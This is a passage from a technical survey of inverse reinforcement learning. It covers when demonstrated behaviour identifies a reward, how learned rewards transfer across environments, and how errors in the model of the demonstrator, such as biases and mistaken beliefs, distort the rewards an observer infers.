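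The method is based on how much the demonstrator's behaviour in an environment would change if the reward changed slightly. Adding a shaping term doesn't change the behaviour, so no amount of data from that environment can reveal the term. For other changes to the reward, the more the behaviour changes, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs. The most useful environment is one where the behaviour depends strongly on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

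The size of the response depends on the true reward, which the learner does not know. The learner therefore starts with a warm-up phase, in which it goes through the list of environments in order. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, it moves to an active phase and always picks the environment with the largest estimated information gain.

Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many demonstrations rather than four times as many. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on how many environments are on the list. A longer list only lengthens the warm-up. By contrast, their guarantee for cycling through the environments gets worse in proportion to the length of the list, because most rounds may go to environments that can reveal nothing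 new. For dynamics not on the list, any aspect of the reward that no listed environment reveals adds a loss that further demonstrations cannot reduce.

The guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, although with finitely many states and actions, each combination can have its own feature. The learner must also know the demonstrator's temperature. If it assumes the wrong one, the loss includes an extra term that more data will not remove. The learner cannot calculate how long the warm-up should be, because that depends on the unknown reward. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues set the warm-up to a third of the total.

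They compared the method with one that Buening and colleagues published in 2024, which looks for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. The earlier method had produced more transferable rewards than choosing environments at random, but it has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations it needs. Each time it chooses an environment, it also has to solve a new planning problem for every past round and every candidate environment, whereas the newer method reuses policies it has already computed.

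The table gives results for random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method collected 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments. The figures are the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, in hundredths. The environments on an evenly varied list all differ to a similar degree, while an uneven list includes some that are nearly redundant and others that are very unusual.

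| Method | Evenly varied list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method (Buening and colleagues) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

On the evenly varied list, most of the benefit comes from using several environments, and choosing them carefully adds little. The choice matters much more on the uneven list. The last two rows show that, given demonstrations from only one environment, copying the policy worked better in new environments than learning a reward. This fits poorly with the usual argument that a reward carries over to new circumstances and a policy does not.

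A second experiment used 100 random mazes on a grid of 49 squares, with three goals of unknown value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the proof does not cover the version without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations, which suggests that the warm-up was longer than necessary.

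The learner often picked mazes in which no goal could be reached. If walls block all the goals but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal demonstrator moves at random. From this, the learner can infer that no square the demonstrator can reach is more rewarding than another.

### Other players as part of the environment

When the demonstrator plays against someone else, the other player's policy affects what each action leads to, much as a transition law does. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower responds. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so it can choose a better policy.

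For example, the leader might be a team of wildlife rangers and the follower a poacher. Suppose the rangers patrol the north of a park on half of all days and the south on the other half. One poacher gains 2 from hunting in the north when the rangers are away and 0 when they are there. Another gains 1 in the north either way, perhaps because the rangers never catch anyone. Both average 1 in the north, so if both always gain 0.5 in the south, they behave identically, and the rangers can't tell them apart however long they watch. If the rangers moved all their patrols to the north, the first poacher would mostly go south and the second would still mostly hunt in the north.

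Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no algorithm can reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level if the leader observes the follower's responses to only one fixed policy, however many times it observes them. A leader that varies its policy can do better. Their algorithm chooses policies that will draw informative responses from the follower, and after K interactions the leader's loss is roughly proportional to 1/√K. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The rate is slower than the 1/n of Villin and colleagues, but the two losses measure different things. The leader is maximising its own reward, and a small error about the follower can lead it to choose a quite different policy.

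## Identifying the reward by restricting its form

A soft-optimal demonstrator's policy determines the reward only up to one unknown number per state. Data from a second environment can supply these numbers, but often there isn't a second environment. The observer can instead assume something about the form of the reward, for example that it depends only on the state. A true assumption replaces the extra data, but a false one leads to a single wrong reward, so it matters whether the recorded behaviour could contradict the assumption.

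### Fixing the reward of one action

The observer could assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. The economists' convention of setting a baseline payoff to zero, or normalisation, is an assumption of this kind. Some machine-learning researchers call the baseline action an anchor. Take the formula of Cao and colleagues, f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], and set the reward of the anchor a₀ to zero. This gives

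v(s) = γE₀[v(s′)] − λ log π(a₀|s)

where E₀ is the average over the next states that a₀ can lead to. This equation has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The rewards of the other actions follow:

f(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) + γ(E₀[v(s′)] − E[v(s′)])

The first term measures how strongly the agent prefers a to the anchor. The second removes the part of that preference due to where the two actions lead.

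In the two rooms with λ = 1, choosing "stay" as the anchor gives v(A) = 12.4 and v(B) = 3.4. The reward is then 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9 for switching from A and −9 for switching from B, which is the familiar shaped reward (0, 9, 0, −9). Choosing "switch" as the anchor gives (−0.47, 0, 0.47, 0) from the same data. The true reward is (0, 0, 1, 1), and all three rewards fit the behaviour exactly.

The first normalised reward fails when the actions in room A swap effects. A perfect optimiser of the second behaves correctly, but only by luck, since the original behaviour gave no reason to choose "switch" as the anchor.

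Normalisation is still useful because it gives economists a single set of numbers to estimate and compare. Their choice of anchor doesn't affect predictions that shaping leaves unchanged, such as the effect of a known charge. Normalisation recovers the true reward only if they know what the anchor earns, as they might for a firm that can close down and earn nothing. They can't check the reward they assume for the anchor against the recorded behaviour. The assumption supplies exactly the one missing number per state, so every policy that gives all actions a positive probability fits it.

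### Rewards that depend only on the state

A stronger assumption is that all actions in a state earn the same reward. Shaping then has to add the same amount to every action in a state, which rules out most potentials. The potentials that remain are those whose expected value at the next state doesn't depend on the agent's action. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all such potentials are constant. (This is also the condition under which demonstrations at two discount factors are enough.) In the two rooms, one action leads to A and the other to B, so the expected potential is the same for both actions only if Φ(A) = Φ(B). The potential must therefore be constant, and the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

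A simpler check works when actions have deterministic outcomes. Two states are linked if, from some state, the agent can choose either one as its next state. The behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The same check works for random outcomes if every state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

Suppose each of the two rooms has a morning and an evening version, and every action takes the agent from morning to evening or from evening to the next morning. The agent can never choose between a morning and an evening, so no chain connects them. A bonus of 5 for every morning step doesn't affect behaviour, so the observer can't detect it.

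Unlike normalisation, the state-only assumption can be contradicted by the agent's behaviour. The agent chooses between the same two destinations from either of the original rooms, so under a state-only reward it must choose B equally often from both. Suppose the effort of pressing "switch" reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. With λ = 1, the agent then chooses B on 65 per cent of steps from A and 84 per cent of steps from B, a difference that no state-only reward can explain.

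An observer who fits one anyway by maximum likelihood will match the overall frequency of 80 per cent and conclude that B's reward is 1.5 higher than A's, when the true difference is 1. The observer mistakes the agent's reluctance to switch for an extra liking for B. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the value function by least squares, so that the reward depends on the action as little as possible. Here that recovers the true reward, including the effort of switching, but only because that effort is the same in both rooms.

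Some false assumptions pass the test. The myopic agent from earlier, which prefers pressing "switch" in A and "stay" in B, heads for B on 71 per cent of steps from both rooms. An observer who assumes a state-only reward will conclude that the agent wants to be in B. After the rewiring, the observer expects the agent to change buttons, but it keeps pressing the same ones.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

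Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-only assumption into AIRL, a method for large tasks with unknown dynamics. AIRL is the method used to train the disabled ant to crawl. It is designed to recover a "disentangled" reward, which leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition law in a given set. For a soft-optimal agent, this is exact transfer.

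AIRL trains two components against each other. A learner tries to behave like the demonstrator, and a discriminator tries to tell their steps apart. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a function that the discriminator adjusts. The learner then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). The second part acts as an entropy bonus, so f serves as the reward. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can do no better than D = 1/2 everywhere, which means that f = log π(a|s).

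Without further restrictions, this is the myopic reward again. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep, and h is a potential that accounts for the shaping. In the two rooms, f has to be −0.34 for heading to B and −1.24 for heading to A. Since g can't depend on the action, the difference has to come from h, so h(B) − h(A) = 1. This gives g(B) − g(A) = 1, which is correct.

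Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h the true value function, up to constants, when the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. The proof does not cover stochastic environments, such as one where the door sometimes sticks. Pressing "switch" in A can then lead to either room, and f would have to equal log π(a|s) in both cases. That would require h(A) = h(B), but then f would be the same for both buttons and could not explain why the agent prefers one. In such environments, Fu and colleagues treat f as a noisy estimate based on a single outcome.

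The theory also needs what they call decomposability, which requires chains of links between all states. In their version, two states are linked if some state can lead to both with positive probability, whether or not the agent can choose between them. Cao and colleagues point out that this is too weak on some readings. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the agent does. All states are therefore linked in the weaker sense, but a soft-optimal agent acts at random even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the difference.

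Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall moved from one side to the other. The second used the disabled ant. The table gives average scores over five runs in the changed environments; higher is better. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps.

| What the agent used | Maze | Ant |
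|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward for states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one in the maze. On the ant, it was the only learned reward that produced forward movement, though its score was about 41 per cent of the true reward's. Without the restriction, AIRL did slightly worse in the maze than a copied policy. The restriction alone was not enough, since GAN-GCL failed even with it, but GAN-GCL had also performed badly in the original environments.

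Restricting the reward to depend only on states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. In a standard imitation test on the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. This is likely because the usual version of the task penalises effort, which a state-only reward can't represent.

### Why AIRL rewards sometimes fail to transfer

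Several later studies found that AIRL rewards transferred poorly. They blamed the decomposability condition or gaps in the proof. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the training algorithm instead. They replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the demonstrator's actions:

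rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

They argue that, as γ approaches 1, this condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying a state-only reward up to a constant. To find out how often it holds, they draw each row of P uniformly at random from all possible probability distributions. They prove that when there are many states, P − I almost certainly has one singular value of zero and the rest close to 1. The condition then holds by a wide margin, so they conclude that poor transfer must have another cause.

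The rank condition does not establish this. Averaging over actions discards how their effects differ, which is the information the observer needs. In the environment of Kim and colleagues, every entry of P is 1/|S|, so P − I has rank |S| − 1 and satisfies the condition, yet the reward is completely hidden. The proof goes wrong where it sets the difference between the learned and true rewards to zero to solve for the potential, and then concludes that this difference is constant.

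The random matrices are not reassuring either. As the number of states grows, they look more and more like the matrix in that same environment, because each row spreads its probability thinly over every state. An agent in such a world could move from any state to any other in one step, which an agent in a maze can't do.

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues are more convincing than the theory. They compared two reinforcement learning algorithms for the learner inside AIRL. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains only on data from the current policy, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses data from earlier policies. Zhang and colleagues argue that correcting for the mismatch between old and new policies adds variance, which disturbs the learned reward. SAC's efficient use of data helps later, when a new agent trains on the finished reward.

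They tested three transfers between mazes and two between ants, including one to an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, learning the reward with PPO and training the new agent with SAC performed close to training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, whichever algorithm trained the new agent. The choice of algorithm can therefore make a large difference, and may well explain some of the earlier failures.

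Another possible cause is that the discriminator trains only on states that the demonstrator or the learner visits, whereas the identification results assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. Gleave and colleagues suspected that errors in rarely visited places made AIRL rewards fail in their maze. Low variance during training would not necessarily remove such errors.

### Tasks with a deadline

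So far the agent has had no deadline. If it has a known deadline and its reward stays the same throughout, its behaviour near the end can reveal the reward, without assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

Suppose the two-room agent has λ = 1 and nothing counts after its last decision. On that decision, only the immediate reward matters, and the agent chooses each button half the time, so both buttons must earn the same in each room. One decision earlier, it chooses to be in B next 71 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the odds is 0.9, so being in B for the last decision must be worth 1 more than being in A. Two decisions are therefore enough to recover (0, 0, 1, 1) up to a constant. By contrast, an agent in A with the shaped reward (0, 9, 0, −9) would press "switch" on its last decision more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

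Kim and colleagues studied such tasks in deterministic environments. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 that starts from a known state follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The behaviour therefore determines the difference in total reward between any two trajectories. The reward of each state and action can be worked out from these differences only if the trajectories are varied enough.

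If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, a long enough task identifies the reward up to a constant when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop the agent can make. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, since staying put is a loop of length 1. The rooms with mornings and evenings don't meet this condition because every loop has an even length. All trajectories from the same start then contain the same number of mornings, so a bonus for mornings adds the same amount to each.

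Kim and colleagues give an algorithm that checks the loop lengths quickly. They also conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values from how it moves through a maze should use a maze that lets the mouse stay where it is.

Cao and colleagues extend these results to uncertain outcomes and to tasks with any known reward for the final state. They show that the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. Different action sequences must also lead to different amounts of discounted time in each state, varied enough to give as many independent equations as there are states. If the agent can meet the first requirement within the task, the second is necessary and sufficient. The environment where every state is equally likely to come next fails the second requirement, because the agent's actions never affect where it spends its time.

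They also give a horizon that is always long enough in deterministic environments. If the agent can reach any state from its start within d steps, and two loops through the start have lengths with no common factor, then a horizon of d plus the product of the two lengths is enough. For example, if A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads back to A, there are loops of 2 and 3 steps through A. Every state is at most one step from A, so a horizon of 7 is enough. But the observer needs many repetitions of the task, because each one shows only one choice at each distance from the deadline.

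The assumption is dangerous if the observer mistakes the end of a recording for the end of the task. A two-room agent with no deadline heads for B on 71 per cent of steps until the recording stops. An observer who thinks that rewards after that point don't count will infer the myopic reward. This reward fits every step perfectly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the behaviour.

### Rewards that change over time

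People's objectives can change during a task. If the reward can differ at every step, the observer is again free to choose a value for every state, now separately at each step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two assumptions that reduce this freedom.

The first is that the reward rarely changes, so the observer should look for an explanation with the fewest switches. A simple procedure can find one, although problems of this kind are usually hard to solve exactly. It starts at the deadline and moves backwards for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour. When that becomes impossible, it records a switch and starts again from there. Shehab and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the fewest possible switches, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

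The proof relies on the fact that the values assigned to states at the end of a stretch don't affect whether one reward can explain it. (The printed argument for this alters the reward on the last step alone, which would itself be a switch. Applying the same shaping at every step of the stretch repairs it.)

Choosing the reward with the fewest switches may not identify a unique reward. If the reward changes at every step, the behaviour is consistent with as many rewards as it was without this restriction. The restriction suits an agent whose preferences change suddenly, but not one whose preferences drift.

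The second assumption is that the reward at each time is a weighted sum of a few fixed features whose weights can change over time. For example, an agent might care only about being in B, but care more as the day goes on. If the observer writes the rewards as a matrix with one column per time step, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Finding the lowest rank that fits the behaviour is hard, so Shehab and colleagues use a convex approximation. Even the right matrix does not determine the individual features, because mixtures of them with adjusted weights can give the same rewards.

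Shehab and colleagues also adapt both methods to policies estimated from limited data. They report that, in several gridworlds, their rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

### Learning features that carry over

The choice of features can also restrict the reward enough to identify it, because behaviour determines the features' weights whenever no change of weights amounts to shaping. Researchers have also tried to learn rewards or features that do not depend on the dynamics of the training environment. Zhang and colleagues describe three such attempts. Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a state-dependent cost meant to withstand noise in the demonstrations and the controls. Szot and colleagues (2023) adjusted the reward until a policy trained on it matched the demonstrations. Hoshino and colleagues (2022) built on AIRL with a method that reuses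 old data, which did worse than Zhang and colleagues' combination of PPO and SAC in the five transfers they tested.

A learned feature carries over to a new environment only if it does not depend on how the actions worked during training, and we can't check this from how well the feature fits the observed behaviour. In the two rooms, the agent heads for B on 71 per cent of steps whether the reward puts a weight of 1 on "is in B" or a weight of 0.9 on "pressed 'switch' in A or 'stay' in B".

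## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every result so far relies on a known rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The observer assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational, then inverts the corresponding rule to infer the reward. Real people follow none of these rules exactly, and Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models. Finding a complete rule would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science, so Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification to remain in all but very narrow settings.

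An obvious remedy is to learn the rule from the same behaviour as the reward. This cannot work without further assumptions.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy a planner. The planner therefore contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's policy exactly.

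They first show that any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. Less trivial planner-reward pairs also exist. Each pair in the table makes the two-room agent press "switch" in A and "stay" in B. The table lists rewards in the order (A stay, A switch, B stay, B switch).

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead to get as much reward as possible | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
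| Plans ahead to get as little reward as possible | (0, 0, −1, −1) |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | (0, −1, −1, 0) |
| Heads for B whatever the reward is | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Watching the agent in more environments does not resolve this. If someone rewires the rooms and the agent still heads for B, it may want B and be succeeding in reaching it, or hate B and be failing to avoid it. Amin and Singh can recover the reward from their experiments only because they assume the agent is a perfect optimiser. If it were a perfect minimiser, the same experiments would return the reward with its sign reversed.

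Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a learner follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. If rewards in the two rooms lie between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 20, so a learner that cannot rule out any reward function always risks a regret of at least 10.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

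When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to output the policy, since it can apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that outputs the policy also needs only a few more instructions to output any of the last three pairs in the table. For example, it can give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to the rest. These degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest compatible pair possible.

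A similar argument applies to reversing the sign of the reward. For any planner and reward, a few instructions are enough to negate the reward and make the planner treat every reward as its negative. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. A pair with exactly opposite preferences is therefore about as simple as the pair that describes the person correctly.

The last step is that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture and support with an informal argument. A realistic planner would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are rational also differ between cultures, and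 a person's own judgements can change. A correct pair would have to include answers to all of these questions, which the policy alone does not provide.

The proofs depend on what counts as "a few instructions". A contrived programming language could express the correct pair in a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can express these basic operations briefly. Even in those languages, a small difference in length can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, but the wrong pair isn't guaranteed to be the longer one.

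Taking running time into account does not solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but not the correct pair with its signs reversed.

### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what a third person wants and when that person is being irrational.

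If the observer assumes only that the agent does better, by its own reward, than it would by acting at random, they can rule out both minimisers in the table and the agent that ignores its reward. This weak assumption does not rule out the agent that likes pressing "switch" in A and "stay" in B, because that agent gets the highest possible reward on every step.

A stronger assumption is that people are close to noisily rational. Shah and colleagues (2019) started from this assumption and trained a neural network to learn the demonstrator's planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe the benefit as very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed the limited benefit to the network's inexact planning.

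Evidence from inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. This works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

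Another reply is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and memory. If we know that a chess player can look only two moves ahead, we need not conclude that they wanted to lose their queen on the third. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult to apply in general. They also object that explaining biases as adaptations to ancestral environments assumes that people want what evolution selected for. That objection has less force when an experimenter has measured the limit separately. Still, knowing someone's limits does not tell us which outcome they are aiming for, so this approach also needs the assumption that people generally pursue what they value.

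### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how wrong the observer's model of the demonstrator can be, and give answers for the three standard models. They suppose that the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the behaviour under the assumed model. The demonstrator actually follows a different model, but never does anything that the assumed model makes impossible.

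They use two standards of success. The stricter one requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The weaker one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Both standards apply to the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
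|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong temperature | Any, if the demonstrator tries every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong temperature | A wrong temperature and some others, with no simple description |
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |

A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies the same. Every difference in Q-value that the observer calculates is proportional to λ. In the two rooms, an observer who assumes λ = 2 when the true value is 1 concludes that B's reward is 2 higher than A's instead of 1 higher.

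The error does matter if the observer combines the learned reward with an amount in known units. With the earlier charge of 1.5 for each step in B, the true agent heads for B on 39 per cent of steps, but the observer with the wrong temperature predicts 56 per cent.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more misspecification if the observer only needs to find the optimal policies. Suppose the agent's true reward is still 1 for each step in B, but it heads for B on 71 per cent of steps from A and 90 per cent from B, perhaps because it pays more attention in B. A Boltzmann-rational observer with λ = 1 can explain this behaviour with the reward (−0.9, 0, 0, −2.2). This reward gives the correct optimal policy but ranks other policies incorrectly. For an agent that starts in A, always switching earns 4.7 under the true reward and always staying earns 0. Under the learned reward, always switching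 earns −10.4 and always staying earns −9.

A soft-optimal demonstrator can also mislead a Boltzmann-rational observer about the optimal policy, because a soft-optimal agent values having options. For example, a corridor might lead either to a lobby with ten doors, each worth 1, or to an office with one door worth 2, with the task ending when the agent goes through a door. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the entropy bonus makes the lobby more attractive, and the agent goes there 76 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann-rational observer assumes that the more frequent choice is better, so it concludes that the lobby is worth more, even though an agent that maximises only reward should go to the office.

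Under the perfect-optimiser model, the observer treats every observed action as optimal, so any mistake by the agent leads to a wrong conclusion about which actions are best. If the two-room agent sometimes leaves B by mistake, the observer must conclude that leaving is as good as staying and, if the reward depends only on the room, that the agent doesn't care which room it is in. Even when the model is correct, the observer may rank policies wrongly, because two rewards can share an optimal policy and rank the other policies differently.

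### Why small errors can have large effects

These conditions treat even a slight change in the ranking as a failure. In their 2024 sensitivity paper, Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance to measure the size of the failure. The distance is 1 between opposite rewards and about 0.5 between unrelated ones.

Skalse and Abate first consider small errors in the policy, which can come from a slightly wrong model or from limited data. Such errors are guaranteed to have a small effect on the inferred reward only if rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different policies. They prove that no model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this property. In the two rooms with λ = 1, for example, opposite rewards can lead to nearly the same policy. An agent that gains 0.01 for each step in B heads there on 50.2 per cent of steps, and one that loses 0.01 does so on 49.8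 per cent.

Excluding very small rewards is not enough, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. With a potential of 10 in B, the two rewards become (0, 9, −0.99, −9.99) and (0, 9, −1.01, −10.01). Both are large, but they still lead a perfect optimiser to opposite rooms.

A better restriction is to require that the part of the reward that remains after removing shaping be neither close to zero nor arbitrarily large. The theorem then no longer applies, and continuity guarantees that a small enough error in the policy causes only a small error in the reward. How small the policy error must be depends on the environment and the limits.

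Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition law, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. For the discount factor, the result requires only that in at least one state, the choice of action affects what state comes next. This is worrying because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

The cause is the same ambiguity that makes transfer unreliable, which is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89, a learned reward that includes shaping with a potential of 100 in B can fit the behaviour perfectly at the assumed discount factor, yet favour going to A at the true one.

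An observer who also plans with 0.89 avoids this harm. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the optimal policy for the learned reward at 0.89 takes the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state, which is also the best action for the true reward at 0.9. The same holds for a wrong transition law, if the observer uses it both to learn the reward and to plan. Repeating the error therefore gives the right policy in the original environment, but the learned reward can be a poor account of what the agent wants.

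Restricting the form of the reward also helps. An observer who knows that the two-room reward depends only on the room, but assumes 0.89, infers a difference of 1.01 between the rooms instead of 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorems describe the worst case and may not hold for a restricted set of rewards.

### How much a better model of bias helps

Chan and colleagues measured typical errors instead of worst cases. They simulated agents with known biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave a reward, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps at a time and calculated the probability of each reward function.

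They created the biases by changing parts of the equation that defines the agent's values. Some agents were optimistic, overestimated their control over events, or gave losses extra weight. Others cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, or cared too little about the future.

The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who considers all 64 possible rewards equally likely scores 4.16. Observers who wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent did far worse than those who knew the bias, and sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. A wrong model can do this by making the observer confident in the wrong answer. In one grid, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. An observer who assumes the agent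 is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

In many cases, observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength made much better inferences than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Observers who knew that the agent was short-sighted also did better, even when they assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness.

An observer with the right model of the demonstrator can learn more about the reward from a biased agent than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated a car merging into traffic with four possible rewards. An observer who considers all four equally likely scores 1.39, and lower scores are better. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer learned almost nothing and scored 1.38, because the driver behaved much the same under all four rewards. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it sometimes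 left the road to overtake, depending on how much it valued speed, and the observer's score fell to 0.69.

These results are consistent with the theorems of Skalse and Abate, though they look more encouraging. Chan and colleagues' observer knew which three states could give a reward and had only 64 candidate reward functions to choose from, which left little or no room for shaping. The tests suggest that a roughly correct model can be enough when the reward has few unknowns, but they do not show that it is enough for real people, who have several biases at once, some perhaps still undiscovered.

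### When the agent has mistaken beliefs

People act on what they believe their actions will do, and their beliefs can be wrong. Suppose the two-room agent has its usual reward of 1 in B, with λ = 1, but wrongly believes that the door out of A opens only half the time. It then presses "switch" in A on 66 per cent of steps and "stay" in B on 79 per cent.

An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics can explain this behaviour exactly. The observer concludes that B's reward is 0.96 higher than A's and that pressing "switch" carries a penalty of 0.34, although the agent has no aversion to switching.

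The two explanations predict different responses to new information. If convinced that the door always opens, an agent with the false belief would head for B on 71 per cent of steps from either room, whereas an agent that dislikes switching would not change its behaviour. An observer who cannot run this experiment has to rely on assumptions to choose between the explanations.

Rawat and Rust set out the options in their August 2026 review. In general, an observer cannot identify the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor together from behaviour. In the two-room example, an observer who already knows the temperature still faces nine unknowns (four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and the discount factor), and the policy supplies only two numbers.

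Economists most often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs by counting how often each outcome occurs. Rawat and Rust note that inverse reinforcement learning methods that work directly from recorded transitions rely on this assumption implicitly, even though they never estimate a transition law. Knowing the reward of one anchor action in each state does not replace the assumption, because the observer must also know the beliefs and the discount factor to determine the other rewards.

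The observer can also assume a reward and infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They attribute the servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. This conclusion depends on the assumed reward. If a player also wanted to save energy, for example, the researchers could mistake that preference for a false belief.

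The two-room observer could do something similar by assuming that the reward depends only on the room and that the agent is right about everything except the door out of A. The log odds of heading for B are 0.67 in A and 1.34 in B. Under these assumptions, the agent believes the door opens with probability 0.67/1.34 = 0.5.

Rawat and Rust add that little work has been done on distinguishing mistaken beliefs from an inability to optimise. Someone who never tries the door may think it is locked, or may not have worked out that going through it would benefit them later.

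### Discounting that is not exponential

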